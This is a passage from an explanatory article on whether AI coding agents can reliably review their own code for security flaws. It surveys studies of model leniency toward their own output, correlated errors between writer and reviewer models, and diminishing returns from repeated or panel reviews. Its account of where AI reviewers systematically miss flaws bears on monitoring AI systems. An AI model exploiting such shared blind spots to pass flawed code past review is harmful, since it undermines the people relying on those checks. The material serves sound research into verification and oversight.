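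The 64.5% figure is therefore less alarming for self-audits than it sounds. Many current coding agents use reasoning models, and a request for a security review already prompts the model to reconsider, perhaps much as "Wait" does. But Khullar and colleagues found that reasoning models were also lenient when explicitly asked for a rating. A model may be good at catching mistakes as it works and still judge its finished code too leniently.

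Accepting a correction may also be easier for a model than finding the flaw. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, gave four models writing tasks with rules that a program could check, such as using only capital letters. When a draft broke a rule, the researchers offered an edit that the program had confirmed would fix it. The models that wrote the drafts, asked in their original conversations, rejected 15.3% of these edits. Different models, shown the same drafts in new conversations, rejected 20.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 12.9 percentage points fewer rejections by the models that wrote the drafts to 2.7 points more.

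This is real evidence against a general tendency of models to defend their own work, but there were only 85 drafts, the models were fairly weak, and the comparison models differed greatly in strictness. For example, Llama 3.3 rejected 15.4% of the edits to its own drafts, while the models compared with it rejected 43.6%. Their strictness may have hidden some tendency of models to defend their own drafts. The edits also showed the models where the problem was, whereas a model auditing its own code has to find it.

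Models can even give in too easily when challenged. Kumaran and colleagues found that when Gemma 3 12B could not see its first answer, opposing advice reduced its confidence by about 2.6 times as much as the advice's stated reliability justified. The model also overreacted when it could see its answer, after the researchers adjusted for the confidence it gained from seeing it. So if a developer replies "are you sure?" to a self-audit that found no vulnerabilities, the model may change its verdict without making it more accurate.

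### Preference, recognition and leniency

Researchers and developers often treat three tendencies as one. A model shows self-preference when it chooses its own output over someone else's, self-recognition when it can tell which output is its own, and leniency when it judges an output more favorably than it would if someone else had written it. Leniency matters most in a self-audit because there is usually only one version of the code to judge, but many of the best-known experiments measure self-preference.

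Some self-preference is justified. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that stronger models prefer their own answers more often, largely because those answers are better.

In that 2025 study, harmful self-preference, where a model favours its own wrong answer, persisted mainly on tasks the model did badly, which are the cases a self-audit is meant to catch.

But a model that gets a task wrong is also likely to judge other answers to it poorly. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated this effect from self-preference. They measured how often a model chose its own wrong answer over a better one, then replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured again. On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference remained after the replacement.

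A smaller effect remained for some models. On a set of Python tasks, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own failing solution over a working one with an average probability of 25.8%, which was 10.3 percentage points higher than when the failing solution came from another model. This gap was the largest of the 11 models tested, and for several others it was close to zero. Roytburg and colleagues also found that step-by-step reasoning reduced self-preference in some cases and increased it in others, although the 2025 study had reported that long reasoning was an effective remedy.

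Models are mostly poor at recognising their own code. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, showed five models short Python programs and asked each model whether it had written them. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success rates on its own code and on other code, was between 49% and 58%, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-5 never claimed authorship in 1,668 judgements.

When the models had to pick their own program from a pair, their accuracy had a 0.93 correlation with how often their program was the longer one. Most seemed to assume that the longer, better documented program was theirs. In the one clear case of self-preference, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose its own programs over DeepSeek-V3's 11.8 percentage points more often than a neutral judge did, but the difference disappeared once the researchers removed comments, type annotations and local variable names.

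The programs were only 7 to 20 lines long on average, and most of the models were small or fast versions, so stronger models might do better on larger projects. A simple classifier trained for the purpose could still pick out GPT-5's programs 93% to 96% of the time after the same clean-up, so the code does contain clues to its author, but the models didn't use them when asked directly.

A model can therefore show one of the three tendencies without the others. Claude Haiku preferred its own programs largely because it favored documented code. Models didn't become noticeably more lenient when they were told in a new conversation that they had written the code. GPT-5 never attributed code to itself in one study, but in another it rated its failing patches too highly when they were part of the conversation. Hiding the author's name or removing the comments may reduce some kinds of preference,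 but neither changes where the code appears.

### What else changes the verdict

A model can be a strict reviewer overall and still be more lenient towards its own code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often judge correct code to be wrong. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a test in which twelve current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs. Each model rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, and all but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones.

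The text around the code also affects how strictly a model reviews it. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same code with either reassuring or alarming context. They tested the influence of how the prompt presents the task or its stakes (framing), the result of an earlier check (anchoring), and the reputation of the code's author (the halo effect).

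| Effect | Average relative gap in detection |
|---|---|
| Framing | 33.2% |
| Anchoring | 23.5% |
| Halo | 18.4% |

Each figure is the gap in detection rates between the reassuring and alarming versions, divided by the rate with a neutral prompt. If a reviewer catches 80% of vulnerable code with a neutral prompt, a relative gap of 33.2% is about 27 percentage points. Reassuring framing lowered detection for every model, as expected. The other two effects were less consistent across models, and GPT-5.2 became less likely to flag code after an explicit report that the code was vulnerable.

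Alarming context didn't make the models better at finding flaws. On C and C++ code, when detection rose by ten points, the false-alarm rate rose by about ten points too. When a model changed its verdict to "vulnerable", it often named a flaw that didn't exist. Overall, the models barely distinguished the vulnerable functions from their safe counterparts. These were therefore difficult cases, and context might matter less for obvious flaws. The halo effect and anchoring were indeed stronger for flaws that require reasoning about a program's state than for flaws with a recognisable pattern.

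Anchoring is probably the most relevant of the three for self-audits, because a coding agent often says its work is safe or the tests pass before anyone asks for a review. An explicit earlier verdict of "safe" lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection rate on C and C++ code by 12 percentage points compared with a neutral prompt. A new conversation removes this influence only if the pull request description doesn't include the same assurance. Shahriar and colleagues didn't test agents' own summaries, so the size of the effect there is uncertain.

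A team can partly offset the effect of reassuring context by asking for a stricter review, though this will also produce more false alarms. A stricter review would help less with the bias in GPT-5's ratings of its own patches. GPT-5's AUROC fell because its ratings of good and bad patches overlapped more, and raising the minimum rating for approval doesn't reduce that overlap.

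## Do the writer and the reviewer miss the same flaws?

They miss some of the same flaws. Programs from different models fail on the same inputs much more often than chance would explain, and the overlap is larger when one model wrote both programs. It is less clear how far this applies to security reviews, because most of the evidence comes from ordinary bugs, exam questions and medical images.

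A fresh-session review removes the conversation that makes a model lenient, but it doesn't change the model's training. A model that never learned that a certain function is unsafe will use it when writing code and overlook it when reviewing code. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that coding agents can replace human inspection, accepts that a model family may fail to flag the patterns it tends to write. The overlap isn't complete, though, since Blain and Noiseux found that models recognised 79% of their own proven flaws.

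### Missing knowledge and misread specifications

A writer and a reviewer can make the same mistake because both lack a fact or because both misread the specification, which describes what the program must do.

Zietsman (2026) tested for missing knowledge by planting one bug in each of several short Python functions. Claude caught five textbook bugs, including a wrong leap-year rule, in every run. Bugs that broke a specialist rule were harder to catch. Zietsman gave five of these to Claude, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and Amazon Q, and ran each review five times. One function accepted a code as the main diagnosis even though published medical guidelines don't allow it there, and no reviewer caught the bug in any run. Another swapped the fuel reserves that jet and piston aircraft must carry. Gemini caught the swap every time, Codex and Amazon Q never did, and Claude called the swapped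 values correct in all five runs.

Zietsman deliberately picked obscure rules, so we can't tell how common such gaps are. In security, the nearest equivalent is probably an access rule that exists only in a company's internal policy, which no model could have learned in training. The remedy is to tell the reviewer the rule. Zietsman had to rewrite the comments in one set of functions because they stated the rules, which let the reviewer just compare the code with the comments.

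A reviewer may also miss a flaw that comes from a misread specification. Suppose a specification lets users delete "their team's files", and a coding agent takes this to include teams that a user has left. The agent writes code that lets former members delete files and a test confirming that they can. The code and the test agree, but both are wrong. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, point out that a reviewer can inherit a misreading from the code or the tests, and that separate conversations with one model may still share some of the same errors. To catch this kind of error, the reviewer has to notice that the sentence has two readings and ask which one its author meant, and knowing more about programming wouldn't help with that.

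Sion and April also ran an experiment with three small Python services. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service from a specification and wrote its own tests. The same model then wrote more tests in a new conversation, first from the specification alone and then with the code as well. The researchers ran both sets of tests on versions of the services that contained 46 deliberate faults in total. The builder's tests detected 85% of the faults on average, and the tests from the new conversation detected 95%. (A model from another provider, in the same role, detected 85%.)

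The builder's code was right in all 15 runs, so the new conversation wasn't correcting a misreading. The builder had just left some of the subtler rules untested. But the experiment did show that reading the specification before the code can expose ambiguities. Sion and April had deliberately left five points open in one specification. Claude raised two of them in at least three out of five runs when it read the specification first, but never raised either when it saw the code from the start, perhaps because the code already contained an answer to each open question. A security review normally starts from the code, so it may seldom reveal that the writer misunderstood the task.

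### Programs that fail together

The classic evidence on shared mistakes comes from N-version programming, a technique for safety-critical systems. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The technique works best if the versions fail independently. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in a million.

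In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

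Let *pᵢ* be the share of inputs on which program *i* fails. If the programs fail independently, the chance that none fails on a given input is *P*₀ = ∏(1 − *pᵢ*), and the chance that exactly one fails is *P*₁ = *P*₀ ∑ *pᵢ* / (1 − *pᵢ*). The chance that two or more fail is then 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that this would happen on 127 of the million inputs. In fact, two or more programs failed on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed.

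This happened even though six of the programs never failed and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not at a computer's limited precision. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical methods. They thought none of the shared faults came from the specification, which had already been debugged in an earlier experiment. Students at the two universities made the same mistakes, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of them.

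Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the result. Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had described the work inaccurately.

One of Knight and Leveson's possible explanations is that compilers and tests catch most of the slips peculiar to one programmer, so the remaining faults are disproportionately ones that many programmers would make. This matters for coding agents, which also run their code and fix what fails before asking for a review. Shared mistakes would then be unusually common among the flaws left for the reviewer to find.

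*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with the same specification, using 23 models and five agent systems, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests and went on to the million inputs. On 429 of those inputs, two or more programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

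The overlap was greater than the ratio of 3.7 suggests. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. The other 21 form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. That count is only possible if 16 programs had identical sets of failures. These 16 came from different agent systems and all three languages, so changing the agent system or the language did not eliminate the shared failures.

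Almost all of the joint failures seem to come from one mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but for a long, thin triangle that circle is much bigger than the smallest one that contains the points, so the programs reported that some sets of points didn't fit when they did. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but this mistake looks more like missing knowledge of geometry. The clearest ambiguity they found was in how to compare angles, and it affected programs from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

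Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and took the majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. Voting removes a mistake that only one of the three programs has, but if two of them have the circle mistake, the majority answer always repeats it.

This is one small program, and the result comes mostly from a single geometry error. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tests twelve models in five languages on 224 programming-contest problems. After programs that failed three basic tests were discarded, a program passed every remaining test for its problem 88% of the time on average. A majority vote of three programs raised this to 90%, and a vote of five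 raised it to 91%.

| Programs in a vote of three | Share of the gain expected from independent failures |
|---|---|
| All from one model | 27% |
| From at least two models | 44% |

Mixing models helped much more than mixing languages or prompts. Even so, the most reliable pair reached 97%, slightly less than GPT-OSS, the best model, reached alone.

Both the overlap and the difference between same-model and different-model pairs were larger on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. That is a bad sign for security reviews, since attackers look for such inputs.

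It is hard to tell how much of the overlap comes from the same mistake. The calculation treats all tests within a category as equally hard, so a difficult test that many programs fail for different reasons counts as evidence of shared failure. On the other hand, one mistake can produce different failures. In one problem about patterns on a grid, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different ways, but most made the same mistake of using totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring where the values were. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest frontier models.

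All these studies compare writers with other writers. A reviewer might recognise a mistake that it would have made itself, so how often two programs fail together does not measure how often a reviewer misses a flaw.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random from the three wrong options would give 33%. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking.

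Models from the same company agreed on their errors more often, by about 2 percentage points in the smaller set and 7 in the larger one. Accuracy mattered more, since Kim and colleagues' regression on the smaller set implies that two models, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would agree on their errors about 14 points more often than two average models. A strong reviewer from another company may therefore still make the same mistakes as the writer.

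The researchers also used some models as judges, each marking other models' answers by comparing them with its own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted any wrong answer that matched their own. The effect was especially strong for some models from the judge's own company. A code reviewer that relies on its own idea of the right solution would have the same weakness.

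However, all the tasks except a set of résumé ratings were multiple choice. Two models that both get a question wrong have only a few wrong options to choose from, while there are many more ways for code to be wrong. A code reviewer can also trace the program's logic or run the program. So the 60% figure is evidence of a general tendency, but it can't serve as an estimate for code review.

It is also unclear whether stronger models share more of their coding mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models in their study failed in more distinctive ways, apparently because they avoided simple errors that the weaker models shared. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. Both results can be true, because Nogueira and colleagues compared which tests the programs failed, while Kim and colleagues compared which wrong answers the models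 gave when they failed. Some questions may also have a wrong answer key, in which case accurate models that all gave the right answer would be counted as sharing an error.

### The same vulnerabilities from three models

In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini to write three office automation scripts each: one to collect product prices from a website, one to send emails and one to sort files. Claude Code reviewed the nine scripts and reported 17 kinds of vulnerability. Nine of these appeared in code from all three models, and 14 appeared in code from at least two. Kahn and Hastings conclude that the risk comes from the type of task rather than a particular model.

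They may be right, but the method may make the models look more alike than they are. The prompt limited Claude Code to five issues per script. It reached that limit on every script, reporting 45 issues in total and exactly 15 for each of the three writers. A script with six flaws and a script with thirty would have received the same count. The limit also encouraged the reviewer to list whatever it noticed first, which could well be the same few issues each time.

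Claude Code then merged the 45 findings into the 17 kinds, and broader categories produce more overlap. The list includes dead code and a missing time limit on web requests, which are not clearly exploitable. Nobody checked the findings with an independent method. The study also can't reveal a blind spot that Claude shares with the three writers, because the results omit any flaw Claude misses.

### A grid of writers and reviewers

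In a better test, several models would write code, and researchers would use working attacks to establish which programs are vulnerable. Every model would then review each vulnerable program in a new conversation, without being told which model wrote it, and researchers would record how often each reviewer passed vulnerable code as safe.

The whole grid is necessary because a model might miss many of its own flaws without having a particular blind spot for them. It might be a lenient reviewer in general, or its flaws might be hard for any reviewer to find. In this invented example, model A misses 40% of its own vulnerable programs and 20% of model B's. Whether that indicates a blind spot depends on how many of the same programs B misses.

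| Reviewer | Misses among A's vulnerable programs | Misses among B's vulnerable programs |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 20% |
| Model B, if A's flaws are simply harder to find | 30% | 10% |
| Model B, if each model has its own blind spot | 20% | 40% |

None of the code studies described so far filled in such a grid for vulnerabilities. Morkonda and colleagues came close, but they used only one model, GPT-4o, as a reviewer.

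*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested every pairing of writer and reviewer among six models on a different task, answering questions about medical images. The models answered questions from five datasets. The researchers kept the 20,394 wrong answers and had all six models judge each one in a new conversation, without saying which model had written it. This gave 122,364 judgements, and every acceptance counted as a miss because all the answers were wrong.

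All six models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models'. After adjusting for how lenient each reviewer was and how convincing each writer's errors were, the odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high for a model's own errors. At those ratios, a model that accepts 60% of other models' errors would accept about 78% to 93% of comparable errors of its own.

A model might favour its own answers whether they are right or wrong. To check this, Jin and colleagues assembled 1,200 answers, half of them correct. The models did favour their own correct answers, but on average they favoured their own wrong answers by 7 percentage points more. The difference was close to zero or negative for three of the six models, including MedGemma, which had the highest odds ratio in the main test. General self-preference could explain much of the effect for those three.

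When the models answered questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, the new answer repeated the old error or was compatible with it in 79% of cases. This is more direct evidence of a blind spot. The earlier answers can't have influenced the new ones, so the cause must lie in the model or the question.

The effect could well be weaker in code. Jin and colleagues tested small open-weight models on questions about images, where checking an answer often means solving the same visual problem again. A code reviewer can trace an input through the program or try an attack, which the writer may not have done. Khullar and colleagues also found that GPT-5, in a new conversation, could tell its own failing patches from its passing ones almost perfectly. It can't have had much of a blind spot on those tasks, although a patch that fails a project's tests is usually easier to recognise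 than a subtle vulnerability.

### Different searches by the same model

Some misses depend on where a model happens to look in a given run. PentesterLab (2026) describes a test in which the security company Aikido ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. Pooling the three runs substantially improved coverage for most of the models, so those models can find some of the flaws that they miss in a single run.

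Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a larger experiment, in which 45 agents received the same instruction to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all could use a shared forum to coordinate and review one another's findings. A separate agent decided whether each reported vulnerability was new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic also assigned independent agents to particular parts of the same projects.

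Claude Mythos Preview agents found 266 vulnerabilities when they worked as a coordinated group and 21 when they worked independently, with only 12 in common. Both sets of agents used the same model, so training alone doesn't determine what a review finds. The coordinated agents built their own tools, specialised in particular kinds of flaw and chose where to search.

The small overlap is less striking given that the coordinated group used about four times as many tokens (27 million versus 6.5 million) and that roughly half of its findings lay outside the directories the independent agents had to search. The coordinated group also found 12 of the independent agents' 21 vulnerabilities (57%). The experiment had no complete list of the projects' vulnerabilities, so it couldn't identify any that both arrangements missed, which are the ones that would show a shared blind spot.

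Anthropic's other experiments on the same page suggest that agents behave more uniformly. When 30 agents based on the same model started building a game at the same time, 18 gave a code branch the same name. In another test, agents were told to create something impressive. More than half chose one of the same two projects, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures. Anthropic expects agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

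These results fit together if the variety in the vulnerability search came mainly from differences in what the agents examined and what they looked for. A developer who wants a second self-audit to find something new should therefore probably ask the agent to check a different part of the code or look for a different kind of flaw, instead of repeating the same request. This can correct for a poor search, but it won't help if the model never learned the relevant security rule.

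## How much does each further review add?

Each further review usually adds less than the one before it, because a flaw that has passed one review is more likely than other flaws to pass the next. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of vulnerabilities, and a team accepts code only if neither objects. Then 4% of vulnerabilities get past both reviewers if their misses are independent, and 12% if their misses have a correlation of 0.5.

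### Two reviewers

These figures come from a standard formula, which Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply to pairs of models judging the same claims. If the reviewers miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the flaws, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The product *p*₁*p*₂ is the overlap expected by chance, which is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 in the example. Correlation adds the rest, 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08. If the correlation were 1, the two reviewers would miss exactly the same flaws and the second review would add nothing.

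A team can reduce the overlap by choosing a second reviewer that makes different mistakes, but that reviewer also has to be good at finding flaws. If it misses 40% of flaws and its misses have a correlation of only 0.2 with the first reviewer's, the two together will still miss 11.9% of flaws, which is hardly better than 12%.

Gorbett and colleagues found something similar when they tested 15 openly available models on true and false statements, reading each verdict from the model's internal activity. Errors were less correlated between models from different families (0.26) than between models from the same family (0.36). But mixed-family pairs jointly accepted 8.9% of the false statements, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another method of reading the verdicts, mixed-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. The statements were short and factual, so the figures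 may not carry over to code.

### Many reviews by one model

An agent can easily run five or ten reviews. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that if the reviews were independent, each clean verdict would multiply the odds that the code is correct by the same factor. That factor is the share of correct code that the reviewer passes divided by the share of flawed code that it passes.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, drops the assumption of independence. In Han's model, each flaw has its own chance *α* of passing a review. An obvious SQL injection might have an *α* of 0.02, while a flaw that breaks an unfamiliar access rule might have an *α* of 0.95. Suppose for now that the reviewer never rejects correct code. After *k* reviews without an objection, the probability that the code is correct is

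*p*₀ / (*p*₀ + (1 − *p*₀) · E[*α*ᵏ]).

Here *p*₀ is the share of programs that are correct before any review. A flaw that passes one review with probability *α* passes *k* reviews with probability *α*ᵏ, and E[*α*ᵏ] is the average of *α*ᵏ over all the flaws the writer produces. The formula divides the share of programs that are correct by the share that pass all *k* reviews.

Later reviews are less useful because earlier ones remove more of the flaws that the reviewer is good at catching. Suppose the reviewer's chance of missing a flaw, *α*, is 0.1 for each of 50 easy flaws and 0.5 for each of 50 hard ones. The first review misses 5 easy flaws and 25 hard ones, or 30% of the total. Five-sixths of the remaining flaws are hard, so the second review misses 43% of the flaws that reach it. The third misses 48%, even though the *α* of each flaw has stayed the same.

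The more *α* varies between flaws, the more strongly two verdicts on the same flaw are correlated. The correlation is the variance of *α* divided by *m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the average miss rate. It is 0.19 in the example of 100 flaws.

Han works through an example where half the programs are correct at the start, the average miss rate is 0.3 and the correlation is 0.3. The last column of the table is calculated from the same assumptions.

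| Reviews passed | Chance the code is correct, if reviews were independent | Chance the code is correct, with correlation 0.3 | Share of remaining flaws the latest review missed, with correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 30% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 51% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 62% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 74% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% | 86% |

After five clean reviews, a team that assumes its reviews are independent would expect about one faulty program in 400, but would actually have about one in 21. After ten reviews, the true failure rate is about 3,000 times what the team expects. If the reviews were independent, each additional one would cut the failure rate to about 30% of its previous level. With this much correlation, a similar cut eventually requires doubling the number of reviews.

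These figures depend on Han's assumption that *α* follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Suppose instead that reviews always miss 11.4% of flaws and miss each of the others 21% of the time. The average miss rate and the correlation are still 0.3, so the results for one and two reviews don't change. But five reviews now give 89.7%, and ten give only 89.8%.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that the correlations between pairs of models can't determine how often three or more models all fail together. Chen gave 330 maths problems to 67 models, and every model failed on 17 of them (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to the correlation of every pair predicted 2.3%. On coding tasks that Chen graded by running the programs, all the models failed 7.9% of the time. These models were solving problems, not reviewing solutions,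 but a team that uses pairwise correlations to estimate how often several reviewers will all miss a vulnerability could also get too low a figure.

### Flaws that no review catches

If a reviewer always passes some kinds of flaw, repeating the review can't raise reliability above a fixed ceiling. Suppose 500 of 1,000 programs are correct, and the reviewer always passes 10% of the 500 flawed ones. Enough reviews will remove the other 450 flawed programs, but the 50 that always pass will remain alongside the 500 correct ones. The share of accepted programs that are correct therefore can't exceed 500/550, or 90.9%. In the formula, E[*α*ᵏ] falls towards 0.1 as *k* grows.

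A better writer raises this limit. If 90% of the programs are correct at the start, the limit is 98.9%, even though the reviewer still passes a tenth of the flaws.

In practice, a flaw that always passes is hard to tell from one that nearly always does. A flaw with an *α* of 0.97 has an 86% chance of passing five reviews and a 22% chance of passing fifty. Han simulated one reviewer that always passed a tenth of the flaws and another that passed the same tenth 97% of the time. Their results were almost indistinguishable with five verdicts per flaw and clearly different with fifty.

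Real data show diminishing returns but don't settle whether there is a ceiling on detection. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra review Python programs that were written by Claude Haiku 4.5 and had passed their visible tests. Of these programs, 110 failed a hidden set of tests. One review flagged 10.7% of the faulty programs on average, and eight reviews together flagged 30.0%. Eight independent reviews, each with a 10.7% chance of flagging any given faulty program, would have flagged about 60%. Going from one review to eight also raised the share of correct programs flagged from roughly 4.5% to 16.0%.

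The eighth review still added 1.9 percentage points, so more reviews would probably have found more faults. A fault that each review has a 2% chance of catching would escape all eight about 85% of the time. It may also be unfair to count some of the misses against the reviewer. Of 57 faulty programs that three reviewing models had never flagged, two models later judged that 44 had specifications that didn't settle what the program should do. These were ordinary bugs, so the rates could be different for vulnerabilities.

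Repeated security reviews can add even less. When Tal and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 at its medium setting five times, it found the same 25 flaws from Snyk's list each time, so the four extra runs found no more of the listed flaws.

### How many independent reviewers is a panel worth?

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, turns correlation into an effective number of independent votes. If a panel has *k* judges, and *φ* is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, the effective number is

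*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*).

Kohli tested nine models from seven families and found an average correlation (*φ*) of 0.391, so their nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise that number above about 2.6, because it approaches 1/*φ* as the number of judges (*k*) grows.

Nine models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. A majority vote of the models was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

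In a security review, one objection is usually enough to stop the code, so a panel fails only when every judge is wrong. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items. At their average error rate of about 32%, between two and three independent judges would have done as well, so the panel is worth little more under this rule than under a majority vote. Reviewers' errors might be less correlated on code, though. People often disagree about the sentences these judges assessed, so some of the errors may be matters of opinion, whereas a working attack proves that code is vulnerable.

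### When more reviews do harm

Real reviewers also reject correct code, and every extra review is another chance to do so. Let *β* be the chance that a particular correct program passes a review. The probability that accepted code is correct becomes

*p*₀ · E[*β*ᵏ] / (*p*₀ · E[*β*ᵏ] + (1 − *p*₀) · E[*α*ᵏ]).

In Han's example, the flaws are the same as in the earlier case, but correct programs pass each review only 67% of the time on average, a false-alarm rate of 33%. That is high, but lower than the 41.5% that Claude Opus 5 had when asked a direct question in AWS's test. The table shows what would happen to 500 correct and 500 flawed programs.

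| Reviews | Correct programs accepted | Flawed programs accepted | Chance that accepted code is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 333 | 150 | 69.0% |
| 5 | 91 | 25 | 78.7% |
| 10 | 28 | 9 | 75.1% |
| 20 | 5 | 3 | 62.3% |

Reliability peaks at five reviews and then falls, because by then the remaining flawed programs have about a 78% chance of passing the next review, compared with about 76% for the remaining correct ones. A further review helps only if the remaining correct programs are more likely to pass it than the remaining flawed ones, so a tenth review may not help even when the first clearly does.

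Han suggests that an agent can avoid the problem by writing a new draft after each rejection, so that false alarms only cause delay. This seems too optimistic, because the draft the agent returns must still have passed every review, and the reviewer would reject good drafts at the same rates as before.

Adding specialised reviewers can have a similar effect. *MultiVer* (Rajan, 2026) used four agents, mostly running on Claude Opus 4.5, to check Python code for security, correctness, performance and style. The system flagged code if either the security or the correctness agent raised a warning. It caught 82.7% of the vulnerable samples, compared with 65.7% for the security agent alone, but it also flagged 85% of the samples in which developers had already fixed the vulnerability. It therefore passed vulnerable code about as often as fixed code (17% versus 15%), so a clean verdict was no evidence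 that the code was safe.

### When the writer is stronger than the reviewer

A reviewer may also miss flaws because the writer is more capable. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had GPT-4o mini review answers to school-level maths problems from Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. GPT-4o mini accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model and 55% of those from a model 28 times as large. The rate levelled off for models larger than that.

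In the formula for two reviewers, a capability gap raises the miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ even if *ρ* is zero. Two independent reviewers that each miss 12% of errors would both miss 1.4%, but two that each miss 55% would both miss 30%. An agent that has a cheaper model review its code could have this problem even if the two models share no blind spots.

Part of the increase could instead arise because a stronger model gets the easy problems right, so its remaining errors are on harder ones. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reduced this difference in difficulty by using only problems that every writer sometimes got wrong. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong maths answers from Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The two Qwen models come from the same developer, so correlation between them may have contributed, but nearly all the reviewers in the study showed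 the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models make fewer superficial errors, such as contradicting themselves, and more often carry an early mistake consistently through an otherwise sound argument.

A stronger reviewer can miss fewer errors but still reject correct work. When Rajput and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 as the reviewer on harder maths problems, the share of wrong answers missed fell from 42% to about 5%. However, GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, which implies that it rejected about 15% of the correct ones.

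### Measuring the correlation

Han's idealised model assumes that a flaw has the same chance of passing every review and that, given this chance, one verdict doesn't affect the next. This reasonably describes one model reviewing the same code in several new conversations. It fits less well when the reviewers are different models, or when one model reviews the code repeatedly in a single conversation and can see its earlier verdicts. Han tested the method only on simulated data that followed these assumptions, so the tests show that the calculations work but not that real reviewers behave this way.

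A team could estimate the correlation for its own agent by collecting flaws the agent has written and having the reviewer check each one twice. If the reviewer misses 30% of the flaws in an average review and 15.3% in both reviews, the correlation is (0.153 − 0.3²) / (0.3 × 0.7), or 0.3. Two reviews per flaw are enough to estimate the correlation but not to find the ceiling.

A test of self-review has to use the writer's own flaws, because a reviewer can do well on planted flaws and badly on natural ones. In Dong's experiments, eight reviews caught 90 of 92 planted defects, but only 33 of 110 programs where Claude Haiku 4.5 had made the mistakes itself. The planted defects were in different problems, which may explain part of the gap.

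The reviewer's verdicts can't replace an independent check of which programs are flawed. In one of Rajput and colleagues' experiments, about 3% of the delivered answers were wrong according to the reviewer, while the true figure ranged from 14% to 32%.

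## Does code get safer when the agent repairs what it finds?

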